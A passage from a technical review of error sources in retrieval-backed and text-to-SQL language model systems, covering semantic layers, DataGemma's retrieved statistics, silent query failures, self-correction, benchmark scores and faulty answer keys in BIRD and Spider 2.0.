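The view that errors move into the query also leaves out errors that retrieval introduces. Suppose a user asks for the population of Georgia, meaning the country, and the model correctly remembers that it is under four million. If the model's query fetches the figure for the US state, the model may report about eleven million. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) explains why such errors are hard to avoid. Retrieval helps only if the model trusts the retrieved text over its own memory, but the model must also reject false claims in that text.

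Agents using Li and colleagues' web services made many errors of this sort. In 41% of silent failures, the agents told the user that something did not exist, and they noticed the failure in only 12%. A model with no search tool would be unlikely to claim that no company with 51 to 200 employees has a vice president.

Those who hold the view can reply that introduced errors make the query more dangerous. That is fair, but it is a different complaint from saying that errors move into the query. The model's memory can even be a safeguard, since a count of zero vice presidents ought to look suspicious. But the model has no memory of the shop's March revenue to compare with the 550.

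## The view that a wrong query is easier to prevent than a wrong memory

A third view is that errors do move into the query, and that this is progress. If a model has memorized a false birthday, a developer has no entry to look up and correct. But a query is a few lines of text in a formal language, so a program can check each part against a list of permitted parts before the database runs it. A query is also repeatable, so anyone who finds the mistake behind the 550 can reproduce it, correct it and confirm that the correction works.

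A database owner can also decide in advance what a query may contain, which nobody can do for the pages an open web search draws on.

### Invented names and misused names

*Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* makes a simple version of this argument. Someone has to check the facts to find an invented claim in ordinary text, whereas inventions in SQL are "directly and cheaply detectable" because the database reports an error. This is right about names that do not exist. In a sample of 50 queries that failed when GPT-4o-mini could not see the schema, 41 used a table or column that did not exist, 7 referred to a real column in the wrong table, and 2 used another database system's syntax.

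The SAL system takes the table and column names from the live database and gives the model those relevant to the question. It then checks the column names in the finished query against the database's list. If a name is missing only its usual prefix, the program adds it. If a name is wrong in any other way, the program returns the query to the model with a list of the columns that exist.

| Outcome for 500 questions | No schema | Schema and name check |
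|---|---|---|
| Right result | 11 | 313 |
| Error message | 488 | 13 |
| Wrong result without an error message | 1 | 174 |

The system removed nearly all the obvious errors, but silent errors rose from 1 to 174. Without the schema, most queries failed before they could return a wrong number. By the paper's estimate, 60–70% of the silent errors came from grouping or adding up rows at the wrong level, and the rest came from wrong joins and from missing or reversed filters. In a further attempt, the model received an automated message that its result was wrong, but it corrected none of the 174 errors.

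In the shop example, a name check would reject order_date but accept shipped_on. The claim that errors are easy to detect therefore holds for invented names but not for real names used wrongly. The proportions may differ elsewhere, since the team tested one small model on one standard practice database and wrote its own questions.

### How a semantic layer works

To keep a model from misusing real names, a system needs information that the schema lacks, such as which orders count as revenue. A semantic layer supplies that information. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes the effect as a change of task, in which the model matches the question to approved concepts and the system then converts those concepts into SQL.

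Rumiantsau and Fokeev distinguish two forms. In the advisory form, the model reads a document with the definitions and still writes the query itself. In the enforced form, the model selects from the definitions and software writes the query. A definition for the invented shop could look like this:

```yaml
metric: revenue
table: orders
formula: SUM(amount)
always_filter: status = 'completed'
date_column: ordered_on
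group_by: [month]
```

With an enforced layer, the model answers the question about March by requesting the metric "revenue" from 1 March up to, but not including, 1 April 2026. The software looks up the definition, adds the status filter, applies the period to ordered_on and produces the correct query from earlier, which returns 500. The model can no longer drop the filter, choose the shipping date or join the items table, the mistakes that led to 550, 300 and 700. If the model requests "profit", the software finds no such metric and returns an error.

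The model can still request the wrong month. If the shop also defines "shipped revenue", the model can pick the wrong metric. It could even request revenue when asked about profit, and the software would accept the request.

In *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL*, Ai (2026) tested a text-to-SQL system on an insurance database. The database records policy holders and selling agents in the same table, with a code to tell them apart, so a query without the code mixes them up. In Ai's system, the model must choose the policy holder or the agent from a list of approved options, and the software adds the code.

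The model gpt-5.6-luna answered 38 questions three times each. With the system, it gave 113 right answers, one refusal and no wrong answers. When it wrote SQL from the schema alone, it gave 78 right answers and 29 wrong ones, and another 7 seemed to match the right answer only by coincidence. Ai calls this "relocation of stochasticity", meaning the randomness moved from writing SQL to choosing among approved options.

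However, Ai developed the system while looking at the benchmark's questions, and excluded six of them after seeing the results. With those six included, the system answered 38 of the 44 questions correctly in all three runs, and direct SQL answered 22. The model writing direct SQL also had no definitions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the definitions or the restriction improved accuracy.

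### Tests of written definitions

*A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob, 2023) reports an early test in which GPT-4 was asked 43 questions about an insurance database. It answered 16.7% correctly when it wrote SQL from the schema, and 54.2% when it queried a knowledge graph, which describes the business's concepts and how they relate. In SQL, GPT-4 invented columns, values and joins. With the graph, it invented no concepts but sometimes connected real ones incorrectly. All three authors worked for data.world, whose platform ran the test.

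Rumiantsau and Fokeev tested the advisory form on three newer models in April 2026. Their benchmark has 100 questions, of which they scored 99, about a retailer's database with 25 tables. Each model answered every question once with only the schema and once with the schema and a document of about 9,000 characters. The document explained which table to use for which question, how to calculate measures such as gross margin, and what to assume when a question was ambiguous.

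| Model | Right with schema only | Right with document | Right only with document | Right only without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 questions | 5 questions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 questions | 8 questions |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 questions | 4 questions |

The document reduced the number of errors by 35% to 43%. It made more difference than the choice of model, since the three models scored within one question of each other when they had it. The last column counts questions that a model got wrong only when it had the document. Some of these changes could be due to chance because each model ran only once. Many of the remaining errors involved calculations that the document did not define, such as percentiles and correlations.

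Cube, the authors' employer, stands to benefit from these results. An analyst who knew the data but had not seen the final questions wrote the document. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, including its own, but any bias towards them should affect both conditions about equally.

Pillai instead used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, throughout and varied what it received. One set of 100 questions concerned invented data about car dealers, and 82 of them required a query. Another 40 questions concerned real complaints about vehicles in data from the US road safety regulator. Some users could see only certain dealers or manufacturers, while others could see everything.

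| What the model received | Right, dealers | Right, complaints | Broke access rule, dealers | Broke access rule, complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full schema | 0% | 65% | 78% | 33% |
| Selected parts of the schema | 0% | 62% | 53% | 25% |
| Approved definitions | 50% | 68% | 35% | 33% |
| Definitions, access rule and checks | 95% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows Pillai's full system, GROUND, which checks each query against the definitions and access rule and returns faulty ones to the model for correction. Pillai concludes that definitions alone are not enough and that the access rule has to be enforced.

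The experiment doesn't establish this, because only the full system received the access rule. The two scores of 0% also resulted from missing information. The model hadn't been told, for example, that service revenue includes only closed retail repairs at active dealers.

The checks also intervened in only 9 of the 82 dealer queries. Right answers rose from 41 to 78 between the last two rows, so at least 28 of the 37 extra ones probably came from the additional information rather than the checks.

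Pillai, who works for the car-industry company Cox Automotive, created the system and the benchmark, and the scoring reuses the system's checks. For 70 of the dealer questions, a program derived the reference queries from the same definitions the system used. The results on real complaints are more independent, because Pillai wrote those reference queries by hand.

On a harder set of 40 questions, none of four models using GROUND left out a required filter or broke an access rule in three runs. But in every run, Claude Opus 4.8 made up a formula for "year-over-year change", which the layer did not define. The open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B followed the rules with GROUND but got only 25% of the questions right, compared with an average of 32% when it had just schema information.

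### Information or restriction

Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, come closer to separating the two. Their agent sees only business terms at first. To learn the real table and column names, it has to send a request to a translator, which turns those terms into SQL. The agent then writes the final query itself. Khoeurn and colleagues replaced the translator with a simple lookup that lists the table and formula behind each term but writes no SQL.

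The paper compares the translator with the lookup on 332 tasks with three models. The lookup did better in all eight settings, significantly in six. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on one group of databases, the success rate was 18.3 percentage points lower with the translator than with a lookup that provided the same information. Two of the paper's authors work for DAQUV, the company behind the agent, so they had no commercial reason to want this result.

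This suggests that much of the gain in accuracy comes from telling the model what the terms mean. The result isn't evidence against systems like Ai's, in which software writes the final query, because Khoeurn and colleagues' agent wrote the final query itself, whichever tool it used.

Models also don't always follow the definitions they are given. In *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026), 104 of 144 test queries did not conform to explicitly stated definitions. Of these, 43 still returned the right value on the current data, so checking that value would not have exposed the error. An enforced layer would rule out many such errors, even if its effect on overall accuracy were small.

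### Missing, outdated and wrong definitions

An enforced semantic layer can't answer questions that its definitions don't cover. Ganz and Perigaud (*Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, 2026), who work for dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer, tested this on 11 questions from the 2023 insurance benchmark, running each 20 times. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, the layer was correct on every run of the eight questions its definitions covered and on no run of the other three. Its overall accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 64.5% for direct SQL.

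Ganz and Perigaud reply that when the layer fails, it returns an error message rather than the plausible but wrong number that direct SQL produces when it fails. That is an advantage, but the refusals also prevent some right answers. When GPT-5.3 Codex wrote SQL directly, it correctly answered the three questions that the layer didn't cover in every run.

They recommend using the layer for figures that go to boards or auditors, and direct SQL for exploration. Ai expects a similar mix. Direct SQL would then reintroduce silent errors, so users would need to know which method produced a number.

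Writing the definitions can also take a lot of work. To move their definitions from one database system to another, Khoeurn and colleagues had to convert 2,502 formulas, partly with an automatic translator. The software still could not turn 67 of the 436 metrics defined for the new system into working queries.

Defenders of this view reply that software can do some of this work. A language model wrote the three additions that Ganz and Perigaud needed to cover all 11 questions. Accuracy then reached 98.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for GPT-5.3 Codex, compared with 90.0% and 84.1% for direct SQL on the same improved database. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reports 220 right answers in 220 runs on these questions without handwritten definitions, though the product tested belongs to the author's company.

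An automated program that analyzes the shop's data can detect that some orders are cancelled, but not whether the shop counts them as revenue. Someone at the shop has to decide that, and would have to decide it for a human analyst too.

Test scores can also make a set of definitions look more complete than it is. Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon (2026), in *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases*, report 94.15% accuracy on 547 tasks. They warn that people who improve definitions by looking at test questions may write the expected answers into the definitions. This raises the score but may not improve answers to new questions.

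Definitions also go out of date. In the study of changing business definitions, 42 of 48 existing queries no longer conformed after a definition changed. An enforced layer makes this easier to manage because a change to the shared definition applies to every later query that uses it. Without one, someone has to find and rewrite each saved query.

The same sharing makes a wrong definition more harmful than a single wrong query. If the shop's definition of revenue left out the status filter, every report on March would give 550, and their agreement would make the figure look confirmed. People make such mistakes. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite audits of the BIRD benchmark that found about 7–10% of its hints missing or incorrect.

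Supporters can reply that the mistake is at least in one place, where an accountant can find it without reading every query. In an earlier version of Pillai's system, a question about the fourth quarter of 2025 returned nothing because the query searched for "Q4 2025" and the database stored "2025-Q4". Pillai added one rule to the layer requiring the model to filter by dates instead of quarter names, and the system then answered correctly.

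## Database questions: how many errors go and how many remain

In 2024, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained Google's open-weight Gemma models to write a question to Data Commons beside every statistic they stated. Google released the result as DataGemma. The researchers scored both the remembered and the retrieved value for the same public statistics, which allows a full count of the errors that retrieval removed and introduced. The models are old and small by late-2026 standards, so the exact rates are mostly of historical interest.

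### A query beside every number

DataGemma first answers from memory. If it states California's unemployment rate, it also writes a question in plain language, such as "What is the unemployment rate in California?", that should retrieve the same figure. To teach it this, the team took about 400 answers containing statistics, had the stronger model Gemini 1.5 Pro add the questions, and rewrote the faulty ones by hand.

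The software that turns this question into a database query matches the variable by meaning and the place by name. The user sees the model's number and the database's number side by side.

The team chose plain language over SQL because Data Commons has millions of variables and relations. Training a model on all their identifiers would be expensive and would probably make it worse at other tasks. Writing the query therefore takes two steps, and either can fail. The model can write a question about the wrong statistic, or the software can match a good question to the wrong variable.

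### Counting removed and introduced errors

The larger DataGemma model, with 27 billion parameters, produced 114 statistics for which Data Commons returned a value. The model's remembered number was right in 16.7% of these cases, the retrieved number in 58.8%, and both in 9.7%. Retrieval therefore corrected an error in 49.1% of cases (58.8 − 9.7) and introduced one in 7.0% (16.7 − 9.7). Both numbers were wrong in the remaining 34.2%.

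| | Retrieved number right | Retrieved number wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered number right | 9.7% (11 statistics) | 7.0% (8), introduced |
| Remembered number wrong | 49.1% (56), removed | 34.2% (39), persisting |

Retrieval therefore removed 56 of the model's 95 errors, or 59%. The total fell only to 47, because 8 of the errors were new.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues put "both wrong" at 27.2%, or 31 statistics. If their other figures are right, this one is too low, because the four groups add up to only 93%. The missing 7.0% equals the share of cases in which the model's question was irrelevant to the statistic. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, has the same gap. Its other figures imply that 39.6% were wrong both ways, but the paper gives 32.5%, and the difference of 7.1 points equals the share of irrelevant questions.

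The paper lists irrelevant questions as a cause of the 27.2%, so the idea that the evaluators may have put them in a separate category doesn't fully explain the figures. 34.2% is the safer figure because a number about the wrong thing is still an error.

The paper gives two causes. In 21.1% of the 114 cases, the query interface gave a wrong response, often a related statistic because the database lacked the one requested. In 7.0%, the model had asked an irrelevant question. Both are query errors rather than false figures in the database, although the interface's errors came more from the software and gaps in the data than from the language model.

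Of the 95 errors made from memory, 56 disappeared and at most 39 moved into the query. These results are consistent with the view that the remaining errors are in the query, but not with the idea that every error simply moved there.

These rates apply only where the database returned data, and about three-quarters of the model's questions returned none. For the larger model, 36.6% of questions failed because Data Commons had no such dataset and 18.9% because the interface could not interpret them. When a question fails, the user has only the number the model remembered. If the model's remembered numbers were wrong equally often in those cases, retrieval removed about 14% of all its errors, compared with 59% where the database returned data.

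### Numbers copied correctly from a table

In the team's other system, a trained Gemma 2 model first breaks the user's question into simpler ones, each about one metric in one place. The system then gives Gemini 1.5 Pro whole tables.

When the larger Gemma 2 model wrote the questions, evaluators found that 98.9% of the 190 numbers in the answers matched the table the system had retrieved. This is much higher than 58.8%, but it measures only faithfulness to that table, so a number copied correctly from the wrong table would still count as accurate.

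Gemini was less reliable when it drew conclusions from the numbers. Of 123 conclusions, 19.5% were wrong, for instance because a country was missing from a list of the top five. Another 4.1% went beyond the data, such as the conclusion, from a median age of 35, that a place has many young professionals and families. No change to the query would prevent such misreadings.

The system also had low coverage. It answered 24% of the 101 test questions with figures from Data Commons when the smaller model wrote the queries, and 29% when the larger one did.

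| Why an answer had no retrieved figures | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or incorrect queries | 40.3% | 30.6% |
| No relevant data in Data Commons | 37.5% | 43.1% |
| Gemini did not use the tables | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| Question not about public statistics | 8.3% | 11.1% |
| Interface did not understand the query | 2.8% | 6.9% |

So many of the faulty queries led to a missing figure rather than a wrong one. Filling such a gap from memory would be risky, since Gemini got only 39% of its 28 numbers right without tables.

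### Types of error in SQL

Text-to-SQL studies usually do not test models without retrieval, because a model cannot remember the contents of a private database. The studies therefore show how many errors remain and what kind they are, but not how many errors retrieval removed.

*A Study of In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (Shen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,340 queries from four text-to-SQL systems running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. The questions came from the BIRD benchmark and an easier one, Spider. The researchers judged 37.3% of the queries wrong and spent about 840 working hours sorting the errors by hand. The 37.3% appears to include 1,905 queries that failed only because of faults in the benchmark or its grading. Without those, about 26% of the remaining queries were wrong.

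The list has 29 types, five of which describe faults in the benchmark. The other types cover 3,655 errors.

| Category | What is wrong with the query | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | It breaks the rules of SQL or calls a function that does not exist | 73 | 2.0% |
| Schema | It refers to tables or columns wrongly, for example by inventing a name | 316 | 8.6% |
| Logic | It contains a mistake that would be wrong in any database | 75 | 2.1% |
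| Convention | It conflicts with how this database stores its data | 485 | 13.3% |
| Semantic | It does not fit the user's question | 1,129 | 30.9% |
| Other | It needs a complete rewrite, or has a rare error | 1,577 | 43.1% |

Shen and colleagues call the syntax, schema, logic and convention errors "format-related", meaning that a checker could find them without knowing what the user asked. They make up 26.0% of the total. Only the syntax and schema errors, 389 in all, stop a query. The other 560 let it run without an error message. For example, one query divided two whole numbers and returned 1 instead of 1.416 because the database dropped the decimals.

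Databases normally reject a query that contains an invented name, but occasionally one runs. SQLite, the database system used in both benchmarks, treats an unknown name in quotation marks as text, so the query runs with a meaningless comparison.

About 40% of the semantic errors on BIRD concerned what the query returned. For a question about whose post was the most popular, one query returned the highest number of views instead of the person's name, which a user would notice. Incorrect conditions, which caused 236 errors, are much harder to see in the result.

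The 30.9% share for semantic errors is probably too low. Another 39.9% of the errors were in queries too far from correct for anyone to identify a specific mistake to fix, and many of those errors presumably also came from misunderstanding the question.

A better model reduces errors that stop the query more than it reduces silent errors, where the query still runs. One of the systems, MAC-SQL, made 786 errors on BIRD with GPT-3.5 and 448 with GPT-4o. Errors that stop the query fell by 82%, from 96 to 17, while silent errors fell by 38%, from 690 to 431. Silent errors therefore rose from 88% to 96% of the total.

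### How many wrong queries run without an error message

*ErrorLLM* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot experiment in which only 3% of wrong SQL queries raised an error. This is the source of the claim on some web pages that 97% of wrong queries run without an error message. The paper's main results include a similar figure. GPT-4o wrote queries for 1,534 BIRD questions, and about 677 were wrong by the benchmark's standard. Running the wrong queries exposed 2.95% of them, or about 20. The 97% figure is genuine, but it describes one model on one benchmark.

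Several other studies allow the same calculation. *NL2SQLBench* (Hou, Pei and colleagues, 2026) ran ten text-to-SQL systems on BIRD with two cheaper models. *ESQ-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-4o on an Oracle database, and *DRL* (2026) sorted 471 GPT-4o failures by type. *Cost-Aware Optimization for Agentic Query Execution* (2026) analysed 52 failures of systems that combine SQL with values produced by a language model.

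| Study | Tested | Wrong queries | Share that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | GPT-4o | about 677 | 97% |
| *ESQ-Bench* | GPT-4o | 20 | 95% |
| *Cost-Aware Optimization for Agentic Query Execution* | SQL combined with model output | 52 | 92% |
| Hou and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | about 520–950 per system | 81–91% |
| *DRL* | GPT-4o | 471 | 82% |
| Hou and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | about 640–990 per system | 71–88% |

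Silent errors are the majority in every row, but their share depends on the model, the database and the system around them. The three GPT-4o results range from 82% to 97%. *UniQL* (2026) compares database systems and finds that they expose different kinds of failure, so a share measured on SQLite may not hold on other systems.

Error counts also depend on the program that does the counting. An earlier version of the analysis in *DRL* could not detect invalid column names, so it reported none. The corrected version found 47 among the 471 failures.

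The share of silent errors also depends on when errors are counted. If a system retries every failed query, almost all the remaining errors will be silent, and a 97% share would then be a sign that the retries work.

### What self-correction repairs

Many systems show the model the database's error message and let it try again. Estévez, Espejo-Moreira and colleagues tested this in *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026). They used the database of ALeRCE, a Chilean-led service that classifies objects in the sky from telescope alerts. It has 25 tables and 304 columns. Astronomers wrote most of the questions, and an SQL expert wrote the reference queries. Thirteen models answered 52 test questions, typically ten times each. When a query failed, the model got one more attempt, with instructions for that kind of failure.

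Most failed queries had exceeded the database's two-minute limit. Self-correction repaired all but one of Claude Opus 4.6's other failures, and the one left named an undefined column. On simple questions, the share of answers with exactly the right rows rose from 84% to 94% when the model wrote the query in one go.

Self-correction did not fix semantic errors, because the model makes its extra attempt only when the database reports a failure. These errors were common on harder questions. The table shows Claude Opus 4.6's results when it planned medium and hard queries step by step and could correct failures.

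| Difficulty | Test questions | All the right rows and no others | All the right columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 32 | 97% | 94% |
| Medium | 10 | 44% | 72% |
| Hard | 10 | 59% | 49% |

Each of the harder groups had only ten questions, so the difference between 44% and 59% means little, but the drop from 97% is too large to dismiss. On medium questions, the model found the right columns more often than the right rows. Estévez and colleagues explain that choosing columns is a matching task, whereas the rows are correct only if every join and filter is correct.

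*An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports the same pattern on a database of crimes in Chicago. The agent's retry loop repaired all 160 queries that had failed at the first attempt. Four to six questions per run still had a wrong result, mostly because the agent interpreted an ambiguous question differently or used different logic. Even a correct query does not guarantee a correct answer, because the model that writes the answer receives only the first ten rows of the result, so answers about longer results are based on only part of the data.

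Some systems also revise queries that ran without an error, for example by asking the model to review them or by comparing several candidates. In Hou and colleagues' tests on BIRD, revision repaired 5% to 51% of the failing queries, depending on the system and model, but only 1% to 18% of those that ran but returned wrong answers.

Revision can also spoil a correct query. On a set of scientific databases, one system's accuracy with DeepSeek-V3 fell from 40.5% to 30.4% after revision. Shen and colleagues tried five repair methods, which fixed 10.9% to 23.3% of the errors and introduced 5.3% to 40.1% more. So the argument that a query is easy to correct holds once someone has found the mistake, but a model that has to find it alone does much worse.

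### Accuracy in 2026

Most of these error counts come from models that are one or two generations old. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on the BIRD leaderboard rose from just under 70% in 2024 to 82% in August 2026. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra score about 85%, while people score 93%. Zhu and colleagues trained a single model to score above the human level, using examples that experts had checked.

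A general-purpose frontier model still gets roughly one BIRD question in seven wrong, though faulty reference queries make the true rate uncertain. GPT-4o did much worse, getting 44% wrong in Hong and colleagues' experiment.

Company databases are larger than BIRD's. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* uses databases that often have more than 1,000 columns, and a correct query can exceed 100 lines. One version of the test has 547 questions on the cloud database Snowflake. DIN-SQL, one of the systems in Shen and colleagues' study, scored 0% on that version with GPT-4o. By May 2026 the best system had reached 90.3%.

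Much of that improvement came from the software around the model. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4, appears in three entries on the leaderboard:

| System using Claude Sonnet 4 | Score |
|---|---|
| Spider-Agent, the benchmark's own simple agent | 25.8% |
| Chat2DB-Agent | 38.4% |
| WindAgent | 61.4% |

Better models also helped. Another system, ReFoRCE, scored 31.3% with o1-preview and 62.9% with its successor, o3. A model has no single error rate for writing queries, because its score depends on what the system shows it and how the system checks the result.

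The 90.3% probably overstates how well the best system would do on a company's own data. XLANG Lab has published the answers so that teams can grade themselves, which also lets them adjust a system to fit these questions. The newest models named on the leaderboard, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, are from 2025, so it doesn't show what the models of late 2026 can do.

Errors also shift to later stages as models improve. *ProSPy* (2026) describes a system for company databases that selects the relevant tables and columns, fetches data with SQL and then analyses it in Python. With DeepSeek V3.2, the system made errors in fetching the data for 27.6% of the questions. With Claude Opus 4.5, it made far fewer of these errors and failed most often in the Python analysis, at 21.4%. With both models, it failed less often at finding the right tables and columns.

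A benchmark score is also little guide to how well a model answers questions that depend on a company's private rules. In *EntSQL*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that Spider, BIRD and Spider 2.0 largely overlook such questions. In Rumiantsau and Fokeev's retailer test, models from 2026 got about half the questions wrong when given only the schema.

Buyers of commercial products often have less evidence to judge them by. In September 2026 OpenAI launched a Data agent that connects to a company's data sources, investigates what has changed and produces dashboards and recommendations. Kerner (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark* that OpenAI published no benchmark results for it, while its rival Databricks released a benchmark the same week.

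## Faulty answer keys and chance matches in text-to-SQL tests

Most published counts of wrong queries rely on execution accuracy, so they depend on a single test database and on the reference queries. If a wrong query happens to return the right result on that database, the test misses the error. If the reference query is wrong, the test can reject a correct query or accept one that repeats the mistake.

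### Right results from wrong queries

Suppose the user of the invented shop asks about February instead of March. The shop received one order that month, which was completed and contained a single article, so the answer is 100.

| Query | March | February |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | 100 |
| Without the status filter | 550 | 100 |
| With the shipping date | 300 | no value |
| Joined to the items table | 700 | 100 |

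A test that covered only February would catch the wrong date column but miss the other two mistakes. The data would need a cancelled February order and a February order with two articles to expose them.

*Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* measured how often a query that follows the wrong business definition still returns the right answer. For example, one definition of January's revenue subtracts the refunds the company paid in January, while another subtracts all refunds for January's sales, even those paid in February. The two figures are the same until the company pays a refund in a later month than the sale. In another of the study's experiments, 63 of 144 queries that followed the wrong definition (44%) were chance matches on the current data, but running the queries on eight small invented databases exposed 137 of the 144. Chance matches are probably rarer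 on ordinary benchmark questions, because this experiment used definitions that differ only in details.

A chance match does no harm to someone who asks a question once, since the number is right. It becomes a problem when a company saves the query and runs it again on new data.

### Errors in the answer key

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi, Zhu and Kang, 2026) audited the 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev (a selection from the BIRD benchmark) and the 121 questions in the Snowflake version of Spider 2.0 whose reference queries are public.

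An AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 first examined each question. It ran its own queries on the database to test the reference query piece by piece, then wrote a report. Two of the four researchers independently checked every question the agent flagged, and all four discussed the cases where the two disagreed. On BIRD, they confirmed 228 of the agent's 274 reports. They then looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same databases and added errors that SQL experts at Arcwise had found in an earlier audit.

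They found errors in 263 of the BIRD questions (52.8%) and 76 of the Spider questions (62.8%). A question can have more than one kind of error.

| Kind of error | Example | BIRD | Spider 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not match the question's wording | Includes the limits of a range when the question excludes them | 77 | 37 |
| The query misreads the data or schema | Counts the same record several times after a join | 152 | 44 |
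| The annotator's background knowledge is wrong | Treats "K-12", which includes kindergarten, as grades 1 to 12 | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | Asks for a diagnosis when two tables record one | 78 | 18 |

One BIRD question asks what percentage of the playing cards without a power value are in French. Of the 31,053 such cards in the database, 14,892 have a French translation, so the answer is 48%. The reference query joined the cards to a table of translations, which lists a card once for each language, and divided the French rows by all the rows, which gave 13%. This is the same mistake as joining the shop's orders to its items, but here a human annotator made it. The text-to-SQL agent CHESS answered the question correctly, but the benchmark marked it wrong.

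The 52.8% includes ambiguous questions, and a faulty reference query can still return the right result on the test data, so the figure doesn't measure how often the benchmark marks correct queries wrong. In a separate random sample of 100 BIRD questions, Jin and colleagues corrected 48. Before the corrections, the best agent had matched the answer key on 73 of the 100, so at least 21 of its matches were on faulty questions.

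Other audits of BIRD also found many errors. *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected 412 of the 1,534 questions in the development set, or 27%, most often by changing only the SQL. The lower figure may partly reflect a different standard for ambiguity. *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (2026) corrected the same set after finding that wrong reference queries had penalised valid answers. It accepted 1,193 questions automatically because three language models agreed on them, a method that would miss any mistake the models share. Alrashed and colleagues also found wrong reference queries while testing verifiers.

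The benchmarks' developers have also made corrections. The Spider 2.0 team reworded 71 of the 121 questions in July 2025, but the error rate fell only from 66.1% to 62.8%, and the changes introduced new errors in six questions. One reworded question asked for a "percentage" of motorcyclist deaths, but its formula divided deaths by collisions, which could give more than 100%. The team updated its reference queries in October 2025, so the 62.8% describes an older version. The BIRD team (2025) released a new development set in November 2025 with clearer questions, revised hints and repaired queries.

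### Scores after correction

Jin and colleagues then ran 16 open-source agents on the 100-question sample before and after correcting it. Accuracy rose for 12 agents and fell for four. The table shows some of the largest changes.

| Agent | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 62% | 81% | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| GenaSQL | 64% | 81% | 6 | 1 (tied) |
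| MAC-SQL | 58% | 75% | 14 | 5 |
| Contextual-SQL | 73% | 71% | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% | 69% | 2 | 11 |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% | 52% | 15 | 16 |

The small sample does not explain the changes in rank. Before correction, the agents ranked in a similar order on the 100 questions and on the full development set, with a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation between the rankings before and after correction was only 0.32.

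CHESS gained 12 points from questions where only the reference query had changed. In 11 of those cases, its original query already matched the corrected reference. SFT CodeS-15B lost points on two questions because it had made the same mistake as the annotator, counting duplicates that it should have removed.

Jin and colleagues also tested partial corrections, which help to separate the effect of a wrong answer key from the effect of an unclear question. These are the averages of the 16 agents' scores:

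| What the researchers corrected | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.4% |
| Reference queries only | 70.4% |
| Reference queries, questions, hints and schema notes | 71.8% |
| All of these, plus the test data for six questions | 70.5% |

Correcting only the reference queries, with the questions and data unchanged, lowered the agents' average error rate from 37.6% to 29.6%. On net, about a fifth of the errors attributed to the agents were due to faulty reference queries.

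The last row shows the effect of removing some chance matches. One question asked which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and in text order a lap of 11 minutes comes before a lap of two minutes. Queries that sorted the times this way still gave the right answer on the original data, so the researchers added a lap of just over 11 minutes to expose them. Making this kind of change for six questions lowered the average by 1.3 points. The sample may contain more chance matches, since the researchers changed the data only where they had noticed a problem.

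### Equivalent queries and the test-suite method

The underlying question is whether two queries are equivalent, meaning that they return the same result on every possible database:

Q₁ and Q₂ are equivalent if Q₁(D) = Q₂(D) for every database D

Equivalent queries can look different. If the shop's ordered_on column stores only dates, "before 1 April" and "on or before 31 March" select the same orders. A test that compared the text of queries would therefore reject some correct ones.

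Two queries are not equivalent if they return different results on even one database, so matching results cannot prove equivalence, however many databases are tested. Equivalence is also undecidable for SQL in general, meaning that no program can analyse every pair of queries and correctly determine whether they are equivalent.

An earlier solution was to test on more databases. In *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) made an average of 94 slightly altered copies of each reference query in the Spider benchmark, for example by changing a number, a comparison or a column name, or by dropping a condition. They generated 1,000 random databases for each schema and kept a small set that could distinguish the reference queries from their altered copies. For instance, queries for people "34 or older" and "older than 34" return different results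 only if the database includes someone aged exactly 34.

A single database failed to distinguish 5% of the altered copies from the reference query, while the 1,000 random databases together distinguished more than 99%. Some of the copies that no database could distinguish revealed errors in the answer key. One reference query looked for cities with a population between 160,000 and 90,000. No city can match that condition, so changing the second number made no difference.

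### Searching small databases

Random data can miss a difference between two queries that appears only with an unusual combination of values. Bounded verification instead searches systematically for a database, with up to a fixed number of rows per table, on which the queries return different results.

For the February question, a single row in the orders table can expose the missing status filter. If that row is a cancelled order for 50 from 10 February, the correct query returns no value and the faulty one returns 50. Exposing the unnecessary join takes an order with two items, which the faulty query counts twice. If each table has only one row, and every order has at least one item, the faulty query returns the same result as the correct one.

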